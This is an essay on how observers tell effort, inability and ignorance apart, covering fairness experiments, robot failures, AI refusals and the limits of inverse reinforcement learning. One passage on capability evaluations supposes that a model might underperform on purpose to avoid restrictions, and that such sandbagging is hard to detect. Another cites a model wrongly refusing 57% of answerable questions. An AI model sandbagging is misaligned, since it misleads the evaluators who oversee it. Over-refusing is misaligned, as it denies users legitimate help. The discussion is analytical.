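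Andre estimated from these decisions that 40% of people reward the effort someone actually made, even when they know what he would have done otherwise. Another 28% reward the effort he would have made in equal circumstances, 16% leave earnings as they are, and 15% always divide them equally. Uncertainty seems to stop the 28% from making even a partial correction. If they had raised the low-paid worker's share by an average of ten points to allow for what he would probably have done, the overall average would have risen by almost three points, well outside Andre's interval.

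Participants were similarly strict in stories closer to ordinary life. In one, a white and a Black employee can compete for a $10,000 bonus, but their boss has never promoted an employee of colour. The white employee works hard and the Black employee does not. Participants gave the Black employee 14% of the money on average, and about 28% if they knew that he would have worked just as hard for a fair boss. For a man who grew up poor and never worked hard, the same kind of information raised the average share only from 24% to 28%.

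In a separate survey, 81% of respondents thought it unfair that the two employees faced such different circumstances, but 96% thought it fair that their different choices led to different outcomes. The second question may have encouraged agreement, because it attributed the outcomes to the employees' choices and did not mention the boss.

### When nobody can see who was lucky

The judges in Andre's study knew how much each worker had done, but people judging the rich and the poor often know only how much those people earn. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, asked whether people who want to reward performance can infer it correctly from earnings.

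The researchers paid 800 online workers to decode letters for 15 minutes. Each worker's earnings, in points, were the number of correct answers plus a random number that could be negative. Then 425 first-year students at a Norwegian business school divided the earnings of ten pairs of workers. Half the students saw the number of correct answers and the random number separately, and the others saw only the total. All the students knew how both numbers varied across workers.

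A student who sees only earnings should estimate performance as follows:

Expected performance = (1 − ρ) × average performance + ρ × earnings

Here ρ measures how much she trusts earnings as a sign of performance. The correct value under Bayes' rule was 0.56, because luck varied slightly less than performance. Suppose average performance is 70 and two workers have earned 90 and 50 points. Three students who all want to pay in proportion to performance may still divide the money differently.

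| How the student treats earnings | ρ | Estimated performance | Share for the higher earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 70 and 70 | 50% |
| Applies Bayes' rule | 0.56 | 81 and 59 | 58% |
| Treats them as pure performance | 1 | 90 and 50 | 64% |

The student in the top row looks like someone who believes in equal pay for all, and the one in the bottom row looks like someone who objects to redistribution.

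Cappelen and colleagues also prove that a student who reasons correctly should, on average, allow less inequality when she cannot tell who performed better. If she would give the better worker 60% but is only 75% sure who that is, she should give the likelier one 55%. They measured inequality as the gap between the two payments divided by their total. If every student wanted to reward performance and reasoned correctly, they calculated, hiding performance should reduce inequality by 0.04. The actual reduction was 0.01, not reliably different from zero. Hiding performance made students 6 percentage points more likely to divide the money equally and 10 points more likely to leave it as it was.

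In the statistical model that best fits these choices, 81% of students want to reward performance, close to the share estimated from students who could see performance. About 10% of students ignore earnings and about 29% take them at face value. When Cappelen and colleagues instead assumed that everybody follows Bayes' rule, the estimated share who want to reward performance fell to 65%, because the model then counted mistakes in reasoning as differences in values.

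The students' own estimates of the workers' performance showed a similar spread, which supports the first model. But they gave these estimates after dividing the money, so some may have adjusted them to fit their decisions. Unlike voters, the students also knew exactly how large a part luck played. Voters can therefore disagree about the size of luck's role as well as about how to reason from it.

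### Changing people's explanations

People who blame circumstances for poverty tend to object more to inequality, but that could be because people who dislike inequality look for explanations that make it seem unfair. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) asked MBA students about the causes of inequality. Of those who preferred equal divisions, 62.5% mentioned unequal opportunities, while those who accepted unequal divisions were the least likely to mention them. Students' explanations may have shaped their views of inequality or the reverse, and the result comes from only 85 answers.

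Piff, Wiwad and four colleagues (2020) first confirmed the correlation, which was weak among 32,064 people in 34 countries (a standardised coefficient of −0.09) and strong in an American sample (−0.69). They then ran three experiments that changed people's explanations, to try to establish the direction of causation.

In one study, 1,027 Americans wrote about either undeserved poverty or poor people in general, and could give any number of their ten raffle tickets to a campaign for a higher minimum wage. Those who wrote about undeserved poverty gave 4.48 tickets on average, compared with 3.90 for the others (d = 0.16). Their support for inequality did not reliably change.

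The other two experiments used *SPENT*, an online game in which players try to get through a period of poverty by making hard financial decisions. Among 611 students, those who had just played it for ten minutes blamed circumstances more than those who had not (d = 0.50) and supported inequality slightly less (d = 0.20). The differences remained a day later. After about five months, the difference in support for inequality was apparently larger (d = 0.48), but only 18% of the students answered that survey, so this is weak evidence that the effect lasts. Some players may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

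Playing the game made students blame circumstances more but did not reliably make them blame poor people less. In a smaller experiment that compared it with *Monopoly*, it did both. If students were judging one person, we would expect explaining away to reduce how much they blamed that person. But someone thinking about poor people in general can decide that circumstances matter more than they had realised and still believe that many people make bad choices.

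These experiments show that explanations can influence attitudes to inequality, but not that players' new explanations were more accurate. That would depend on how well the game represents poverty.

### Circumstances that reduce effort

Feagin's classes and the experiments on merit both contrast effort with circumstance. But circumstances also affect what people know, what they can do and whether trying is worth their while. Suppose Tom has been unemployed for a year and has stopped applying for jobs. According to the naive utility calculus, he should apply only if:

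chance of getting the job × value of the job > cost of applying

Suppose a job is worth 20 units to a job seeker and the effort of applying is equivalent to losing one unit. He should apply if his chance of getting the job is 1 in 10, but not if it is 1 in 50. He may therefore give up because his chance is too low, because applying takes too much effort, or because he doesn't value the job enough.

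| Why Tom does not apply | His chance | Value of the job to him | What could change his mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wrongly thinks his chance is 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 20 | Hearing the real odds |
| He lacks a qualification | 1 in 50 | 20 | Training |
| Employers reject people from his area | 1 in 50 | 20 | Fairer employers |
| He would rather not work | 1 in 10 | 5 | Better pay |

A neighbour who sees only that Tom has stopped applying may call him lazy in all four cases, but wanting the job less explains his inactivity in only one. In the other three, he wants it as much as an applicant with good prospects does.

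Mistaken beliefs about what effort achieves can also distort how people see whole groups. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models a society with false beliefs about how productive each group's effort is. In the model, one group does work harder, but society overestimates the gap because it uses those false beliefs to infer effort.

There are still reasons to judge people by the effort they actually make. Andre notes that people may have less reason to work if they can earn the same reward by showing that they would have worked under better conditions. The worker who did more also gave up more of his time. And usually nobody can check what Tom would have done with better prospects, so anyone in his position could claim that they would have worked hard.

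The economist John Roemer argued in 1993 that people who are not responsible for their circumstances are also not responsible for the poor choices those circumstances induce. If a low rate of pay should not reduce what a worker deserves, it seems inconsistent to let it do so by discouraging him. Roemer suggested comparing people only with others in the same position. In Andre's experiment, this would mean that someone who completed 8 tasks at the low rate, where the average was 5, showed more merit than someone who completed 12 at the high rate, where the average was 16.8.

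To make this comparison, people must decide which circumstances to count. Andre points out that a taste for hard work may itself come from genes or upbringing. If people allow for every such influence, they may have nothing left to reward, but if they ignore them all, they will treat Tom's four situations alike.

The better rule probably depends on what people are deciding. Actual effort is a strong basis for paying for finished work, because one worker collected the addresses and the other did not, but a weaker basis for deciding whether Tom would work if he had a fair chance. Some people seem to make a similar distinction. Andre found that judges gave more weight to what a worker would have done when the judges were handing out an extra $20 instead of dividing existing earnings, and when the unequal rates had come about unfairly. Andre also suggests that people who reward only actual effort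 may support making circumstances more equal beforehand, for example through better schools, even if they oppose compensating adults later for choices that bad schools encouraged.

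## How people read the failures and refusals of robots and AI assistants

A delivery robot that stops at a step instead of bringing the parcel to the door may have no record of where the door is, be unable to climb, or have instructions to stay off private property. Engineers can build a robot that doesn't do something it is able to do, and people tend to treat this as unwillingness, whether or not a robot can want anything. Unlike a neighbour or colleague, a machine also has designers who can decide how much its failures reveal.

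### A robot that acts out its attempt

When a robot grips a cup that is too heavy for it and stops, an observer may not know whether it was going to lift the cup or push it, or whether its software has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot act out an attempt instead of simply stopping. Its hand stayed on the cup while its elbow made the upward motion the hand would have made in a lift.

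The robot finds this movement by solving an optimisation problem:

minimise c(ξ) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

Here ξ is the sequence of the robot's positions. The sum is smaller for smoother movements, and a larger λ makes smoothness matter less. The hand has to stay where it got stuck, and the robot must not hit anything. The cost c is lower the more the movement resembles the one the robot could not make. In the version that worked best, it is:

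c(ξ) = −Σ |v| × |m| × (cos θ)ᵏ

This sum covers the robot's elbow, shoulder and base. For each of them, v is its movement, m is the movement the hand could not complete, and θ is the angle between the two. Large movements in the direction of m score highest, and k sets how much direction matters. When k is 3, moving the elbow at 60 degrees to m counts for an eighth as much as moving it equally far in the direction of m.

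Kwon and colleagues also tried making each part of the arm move as it would in a successful action. This copied the action more faithfully but was more confusing. In a successful push, the elbow moves inwards as the arm straightens, so the stuck robot swung to the left.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the acted-out attempt. The others saw the best existing method, in which the robot backed away and repeated the movement that had failed. When ranking four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the right one first, compared with 60% of the second.

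Participants also ranked five possible causes. The wrong ones included a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission, so participants had to distinguish inability from ignorance. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 after the acted-out attempt and 3.02 after the repeated failure. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so people apparently learned nothing about the cause from watching the robot fail repeatedly. People who saw the acted-out attempt could hardly have averaged a perfect 1, because another option, that the robot was not strong enough, is also a fair description when a cup is too heavy.

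This work is early and applies only to some kinds of failure. A robot that cannot see the cup, for example, has no blocked movement to act out. The robot also has to diagnose its own problem correctly. And a robot ordered not to lift the cup could make exactly the same movements, so the movements alone don't show that it is unable to lift it.

In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people were somewhat more willing to use a guide robot that stated its limitations (an average of 4.57, compared with 4.26), while hearing its intentions made no reliable difference. Stating limitations seems to have worked by making people like the robot more, not by making it less ambiguous.

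### Blame for what a machine did

Researchers disagree about whether people blame machines more than they blame one another. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the answer depends on the comparison. When a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In another study, they blamed automated drivers more. In a third, they blamed a person, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally.

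*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a story in which incompetence could not explain the harm. A user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45, and they thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses. The story involves only the user and the AI, though, so participants who thought a developer should have prevented the hacking could not blame one.

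### A wrong button and a broken promise

Much of the research on trust in machines distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. The review *AI Apology* (2024) describes competence failures as mistakes that come from a system's limitations, and integrity failures as those in which the system appears indifferent to the user. It adds a third kind, failures of benevolence, in which the system appears malicious.

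In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) compared competence and integrity while keeping the robot's action the same. Each of 82 participants played a shooting game against a small humanoid robot, which promised not to freeze their spaceship and then froze it. The robot either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button. The table gives the share of participants who froze the robot's ship at their first opportunity.

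| Robot's reaction to freezing the ship | It then apologised | It then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | 14% | 29% |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | 30% | 60% |

Freezing the robot earned participants fewer points on average than their other option, so those who did it were usually giving up points to retaliate. Overall, 45% retaliated when the robot had celebrated and 21% when it had blamed a mistake. The difference had disappeared by their second opportunity to retaliate.

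A robot that celebrates and then denies everything is obviously lying, but that may not explain the 60%. Participants in that group agreed less strongly that the robot had lied to them than those who saw it celebrate and apologise, perhaps because the robot admitted breaking a promise when it apologised. Trust ratings after the game were highest when the robot had blamed a mistake and apologised, but they still averaged only 3.54 on a seven-point scale, so participants did not treat the mistake as a full excuse.

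Only the robot's own remark distinguished a mistake from an intentional act. A manufacturer could therefore program a robot to say it had pressed the wrong button, whatever had really happened. Sebo and colleagues warn that this would mislead people about what a robot can do and what it is likely to do next.

### A robot that is busy

A machine can also decline for a good reason. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the players called it, because it was helping somebody out of the building where they could not see it. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the others that it couldn't come yet because it had to help someone evacuate first. The table shows how much the players trusted the robot on a scale from 1 to 10.

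| Robot's message | Before | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Helping someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly softened people's first reaction, but their trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at first and think about the reason later. The evidence for the recovery is mixed. On a longer trust questionnaire, scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. Only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two falls were almost the same size.

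The robot said it was unable to come, although it could have come and had something more important to do. That wording may have been wise. Webb and colleagues describe a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming something outside the robot restored trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity restored it least. People also choose an outside cause when they mention a flat tyre to explain why they missed a dinner.

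According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate, and a broken promise does more damage than a simpler repair that fails. This response is reasonable, for the same reason that a tenant should suspect a landlord whose mistakes are always in his own favour.

### "I don't know", "I can't" and "I won't"

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the examples of a household robot that doesn't bring a sandwich because it can't get the ingredients, and another that doesn't bring a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. An AI assistant on a screen could answer both requests with "I can't help with that." Its users usually have only its words to judge by, so they might not be able to tell whether it was unable or unwilling to help.

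| What is wrong | A clear reply | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know when your flight leaves." | Paste in the booking |
| Inability | "I can't open this type of file." | Convert the file |
| Refusal | "I won't write a threat to your neighbour." | Ask for a polite letter |

The reply "I can't help with that" fits all three rows because "can't" in English also covers what a speaker is not allowed to do. Users may waste time supplying more information if they mistake a refusal for ignorance, or think the assistant has accused them of something if they mistake ignorance for a refusal.

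In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models and sorted the replies that did not comply by the reason they gave. About 70% called the request wrong or harmful, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. The older models were the vaguest. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92%.

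Newer models therefore seem to blur the three meanings less, at least for requests like these. Li and colleagues used only requests that a safety filter had labelled unsafe, so the results do not show how clearly assistants distinguish ignorance from inability when they answer harmless requests, such as a question about a train timetable. Li and colleagues also point out, citing Weiner, that a claim of inability puts the responsibility on the assistant, a rule puts it on the company, and an ethical objection puts it on the user. They did not test whether users feel blamed.

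### How users judge a refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated an assistant's replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were correct, some were false, and for most participants the assistant declined to answer two or four questions. It either said only that it was unable to answer, or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. The added reason turns an unexplained "can't" into a "don't know". The table gives average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

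| Refusals out of 18 | No reason | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare but made no reliable difference when they were more common. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They did not have to act on any of the answers, so a false one did them no harm. Someone who had missed a flight because of a false answer would probably have preferred "I don't know".

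Refusing some questions did not make the assistant's other answers seem more accurate. In this experiment, half of the answers were false however often the assistant declined, so participants who judged each answer on its merits had no reason to think that the refusals showed good judgment. In principle, refusing should make the other answers seem more accurate. If an assistant knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the rest, 80% of its answers are right. If it declines half of the questions it does not know, 89% of the answers it gives are right.

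The experiment did not include an assistant that said "I won't". *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it used requests that an assistant might decline on safety grounds. The researchers gave 480 people requests to make, each with an innocent or a harmful purpose, and varied the reply. A bare refusal such as "I can't answer that" got the worst ratings. Giving a reason or offering a related topic helped. The best-rated alternative to full help was a general answer without usable details, which had less than half the negative effect of the bare refusal. The assigned purpose made very little difference.

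Zheng and colleagues recommend this partial answer, but they define it as deliberately vague and without any statement of refusal. Someone who receives one cannot tell whether the assistant has no more information or is withholding some. Partial answers may therefore be popular partly because people don't notice that they have been refused. Participants were also role-playing, and someone who really needed the details might be more annoyed by a vague answer than by an honest "no".

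### A model that users called lazy

Users may infer unwillingness even when an assistant has not refused anything. In late 2023, many people complained that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, had become "lazy". They said it wrote part of a program and left comments telling them to fill in the rest, or described how to do a task instead of doing it.

The inference was understandable. These users remembered the model finishing similar jobs, which made inability less plausible, and it had described what the missing part should do, so ignorance did not explain the omission. In a person, that combination usually means a lack of effort. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional and that a model's behaviour can be unpredictable. In January 2024, it released a version meant to reduce the "laziness".

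OpenAI replied that it had not meant to make the model do less, but this did not address whether the model could have done more. A user could test that by asking for the missing part. If the model then wrote it, the earlier omission was not due to inability. It was not necessarily due to anything like reluctance either, because training that rewards short answers could produce the same behaviour.

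### Why a low score does not prove inability

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. If a model fails to break into a practice computer network, it may lack the necessary facts, know them but lack the skill to use them, or be able to break in but not do so. The evaluator may also have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, so it lacked the opportunity.

Open refusals are the easiest to notice, but they still make a model's score hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and declines 50. Its score is 20% if refusals count as failures and 40% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it could have solved every task it declined, it was capable of 70%. Refusals can be this common in practice. Nahar and colleagues cite a test of factual questions in which one version of Llama 3.1 wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

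Withheld effort is harder to detect, because nothing in a poor answer shows that the model could have done better. Developers may have trained the model to do badly on dangerous tasks, or it might do worse on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions on it. As in the box-lifting contests, a success is more informative than a failure, because it shows that the model can do the task, unless it had already seen the solution or was lucky.

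Evaluators can vary the conditions of a test to learn why a model failed, though offering it a larger prize reveals little. If its score rises sharply when they give it a manual, it probably lacked information. If a little extra training on similar tasks is enough to raise the score, the model probably had most of the skill already. If nothing helps, the model is more likely to be unable to do the task, but a model that withheld effort under all these conditions would also keep failing.

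### A model that never saw the material

Developers can also reduce a dangerous ability by controlling what a model learns. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights, the files that let others run and modify it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed this data from both the text the model learned from and the exercises it practised on. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

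This is mainly induced ignorance, though removing the exercises will also have reduced the model's skill. It differs from a refusal because the model fails at some attacks even when it complies. The difference matters most once the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model, and training it to stop refusing may take much less work than teaching it what it never learned.

No one could have learned any of this from the 81% score alone. The cause is clear only because Moonshot compared two versions that differed in their training material, which is Kelley's test applied to a machine. Although the model failed twice as often (19% of the time instead of 9.5%), it still did better than its predecessor, so the effect was limited. Its general programming skill probably makes up for much of what it was not taught.

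### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An evaluator can also give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether models fail by reliably pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually took at least 30 samples for each question and divided the error into two parts:

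error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For programming tasks, the researchers measured it from the tests that a finished program has to pass. If the model passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

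| Chance of passing each test | Average error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% on all four | 50% | 50% |
| 90% on all four | 10% | 90% |

The first two models make the same number of errors, but the first always fails the same tests. The third is the best programmer but the most incoherent by this measure, because its few errors are all on tasks it can usually do.

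Hägele and colleagues found that AI models' errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety were more inconsistent when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more steps. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger models in one family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were as inconsistent as smaller models or more so, but this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency.

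Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They caution that they could measure bias only on tasks with a right answer, and they think their tasks rewarded what the designers wanted. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

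The split also doesn't match the difference between incompetence and bad intentions. A model that knows nothing about a question may guess differently each time, so ignorance can look erratic. Deliberate failure can look partly erratic too. If a model knows the answer to a four-option question but always picks one of the three wrong options at random, a third of its error counts as variance under the Brier score, one of the measures Hägele and colleagues used, even though every error is deliberate.

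Consistent errors are just as ambiguous, since a wrong goal and a persistent flaw in planning can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that always books the most expensive flight may have learned to prefer expensive flights, or it may be reading the price column in reverse order. Its owner could find out which by giving it a list with one flight per line and the prices written in words.

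## Comparison with separating values from rationality in value learning

The owner who rewrites the list of flights assumes that an assistant that prefers expensive flights will keep booking them when the list looks different. Without some assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour, no test could distinguish a strange preference from a mistake. Researchers who want machines to learn people's values from their behaviour have proved a version of this claim, which also applies to human observers.

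### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. One is to make a machine copy someone, such as a skilled driver, in which case the inferred reward need not be the driver's real one as long as the machine drives well. The other is to learn what the driver values, and this does require the inferred reward to be the real one.

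The usual set-up lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads from one situation to another. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. To infer a reward from a policy, an algorithm needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The most common models assume either that the agent always takes the best action or that it follows the softmax rule.

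Even a perfectly rational agent's choices leave some ambiguity about its rewards. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would change none of the agent's choices. Other ambiguity matters more, but observation can resolve it. A student who takes the bus to campus may be going to the library or the gym, and an observer can find out which by watching her on a day when the library is closed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that more observation does not necessarily remove, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

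### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all biases and errors:

p(R) = π

Here p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. The observer knows the whole policy and wants to find the other two. According to the theorem, for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. The proof takes two lines:

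1. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π.

The proof is short because nothing restricts what a planner can be. The result is still strong because it holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, including any test the observer might set.

The same problem appears in Bayes' rule. To judge how well a reward explains a policy, the observer has to average over planners:

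P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

An observer cannot infer a person's goal from her actions without a prior over planners, meaning a prior over how she turns goals into actions. Suppose a student who knows the answer to an exam question leaves it blank. She wants either to get marks or to fail. A sensible student does what serves her goal 90% of the time, and a perverse one does the opposite 90% of the time. If the observer is 99% sure that she is sensible, he should expect a blank 11% of the time if she wants marks and 89% of the time if she wants to fail, so the blank is strong evidence that she wants to fail. If he thinks she is equally likely to be sensible or perverse, he should expect a blank half the time whichever she wants, so he learns nothing about her goal.

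Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a machine that tries to serve a person without knowing the person's reward function. Using a theorem by Everitt and others, they show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall. The machine cannot rule out that reward function by watching the person, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with some planner.

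### Three explanations of a blank answer

Suppose a student leaves question 7 blank but would answer it if someone showed her the formula. The sensible explanation is that she wants marks and has forgotten the formula. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit her behaviour just as well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Why she would answer if she saw the formula |
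|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | The routine includes answering in that case |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the action she wants most | She wants a blank without the formula and an answer with it |
| To do anything except what she does | She takes the action she wants least | Answering is now what she wants least |

In the second pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The third pair reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. An observer can reverse the sensible explanation in the same way, by supposing that the student wants to fail and chooses whatever makes failure least likely.

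Showing someone the missing information, normally a good test of ignorance, does not help here because each pair already accounts for the result. The choice between the pairs would still matter a great deal to a tutor. A tutor who accepted the first explanation would see no reason to help the student, one who accepted the second would help her leave the question blank, and one who accepted the third would want her to do anything else.

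### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

One could object that these explanations are contrived and that observers should prefer simpler ones. To test this objection, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a pair fits the policy, running its planner on its reward computes the policy. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A degenerate pair consists of that description and a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "want exactly this". Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and each short instruction takes 20. Then every pair takes at least 9,980 bits, and each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most 10,060.

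The degenerate pairs don't have to list everything the student does, which would take much longer than saying "she wants marks". If the shortest description of her behaviour is that she acts like someone who wants marks and forgets formulas, then in the second pair, she wants to act exactly like such a person. Anything that makes her behaviour easier to describe makes the degenerate pairs shorter too.

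Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is longer because it also has to specify how much of her behaviour is error. Their example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. A full account must state how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has written out a sensible pair for a real person. Their argument about the reversed pair does not depend on it. Reversing both parts takes one short instruction, so "she wants marks" and "she wants to fail" belong to explanations of nearly equal length.

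The result depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to represent the sensible pair with a single symbol, but its designer would already have to know which pair is sensible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't seem to help either. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but an observer could still combine them, for example by treating the student as indifferent in half of all situations and as wanting exactly what she does in the rest.

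### Where ignorance and inability belong

The formal problem has two unknowns, while an observer of a failed action has at least three.

| Why the student left the question blank | Where it belongs in the formal model |
|---|---|
| She wanted to fail | The reward function |
| She had forgotten the formula | The planner, unless the model represents beliefs separately |
| She spent too long on question 6 | The planner |
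| She had broken her hand | The available actions |

The planner therefore combines ignorance with poor planning, but a teacher needs to tell them apart. A model can separate the two by giving beliefs their own variable, as Baker and colleagues did for the student looking for lunch. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) also starts from a formula for inferring an agent's goal and beliefs together. But it then assumes the agent knows everything about its surroundings, so it cannot explain a failure by ignorance.

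Modelling beliefs separately does not avoid the theorem, because a planner that ignores both beliefs and rewards would still fit any behaviour. It helps only if the observer also assumes something about how people use their beliefs, for example that a student who wants marks will not write down a formula she thinks is wrong.

The theorem takes the available actions and their effects as known. An observer who does not know that the student's hand is broken therefore has a harder problem than the one Armstrong and Mindermann studied. If he assumes that she could have written an answer, he may conclude that she did not want to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and others in which wrong assumptions about an agent's options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

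Lack of mental skill is harder to classify. A student who cannot do algebra can still physically write the right answer, so one description is that the action is available but her planner fails to find it. A researcher could also treat "solve the equation" as an action that she does not have. Both descriptions predict that she will leave the answer blank, so the choice between them depends on the model's purpose.

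### Why a larger prize is informative

In the box-lifting study, raising the prize helped observers distinguish a weak contestant from one who was not trying, but only because they assumed that people try harder for more money. In the earlier example with small numbers, after the contestant failed for $10, there was a 33% chance that she was strong enough to lift the box. If she also fails for $20, the observer should update that estimate based on how he expects a strong contestant to respond to the larger prize.

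| Chance that a strong contestant makes a full effort for $20 | Chance that this one is strong enough after failing again |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% |

If larger prizes made people try less, an observer would learn almost nothing about her strength from her second failure. Under any of these assumptions, a success would prove that she was strong enough, but it would not explain her first failure. An observer who concludes that she didn't think $10 was worth the effort is again assuming that people work harder for what they value more.

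He could check part of this by offering both prizes to people whose strength he already knows. If they lift more for $20, he learns that larger prizes increase effort. But this doesn't show that they want the money, because people who disliked money and perversely worked for it would lift just as much.

### What people's agreement shows

People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

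This is a good argument that people rely on more than the behaviour they see. Otherwise, some of them should conclude that the student wanted the blank, and hardly anybody would. The argument does not show where people's assumptions come from. They may be innate, children may learn them from what adults say about other people, or people may think that others are much like themselves. The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

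Agreement does not show that people are right. If everybody in an office assumes that people who miss deadlines do not care, they will agree about the colleague whose laptop broke, and they will all be wrong. Predicting her behaviour correctly would not prove them right about her desires either. An observer who has seen only some of a student's behaviour can reject the explanation that she follows a made-up routine when she departs from it. But he can never reject the reversed explanation this way, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and acts against her own desires, because it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible explanation in every situation.

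This limits what many experiments on inverse planning can show. Baker and colleagues' model closely matched their participants' judgments about which food the student liked, but the student was an animation, so there was no real preference to check those judgments against. Competence is easier to check, and Mercier and colleagues compared people's predictions with real quiz results. Asking people what they want is a less direct check, because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality*, interpreting the answers requires assumptions about people's biases. They therefore tested their own methods on simulated people whose rewards they had chosen.

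### Learning someone's mistakes from known goals

Behaviour alone cannot reveal both the planner and the reward, so every workable method needs further assumptions or information. One option is to start with tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants.

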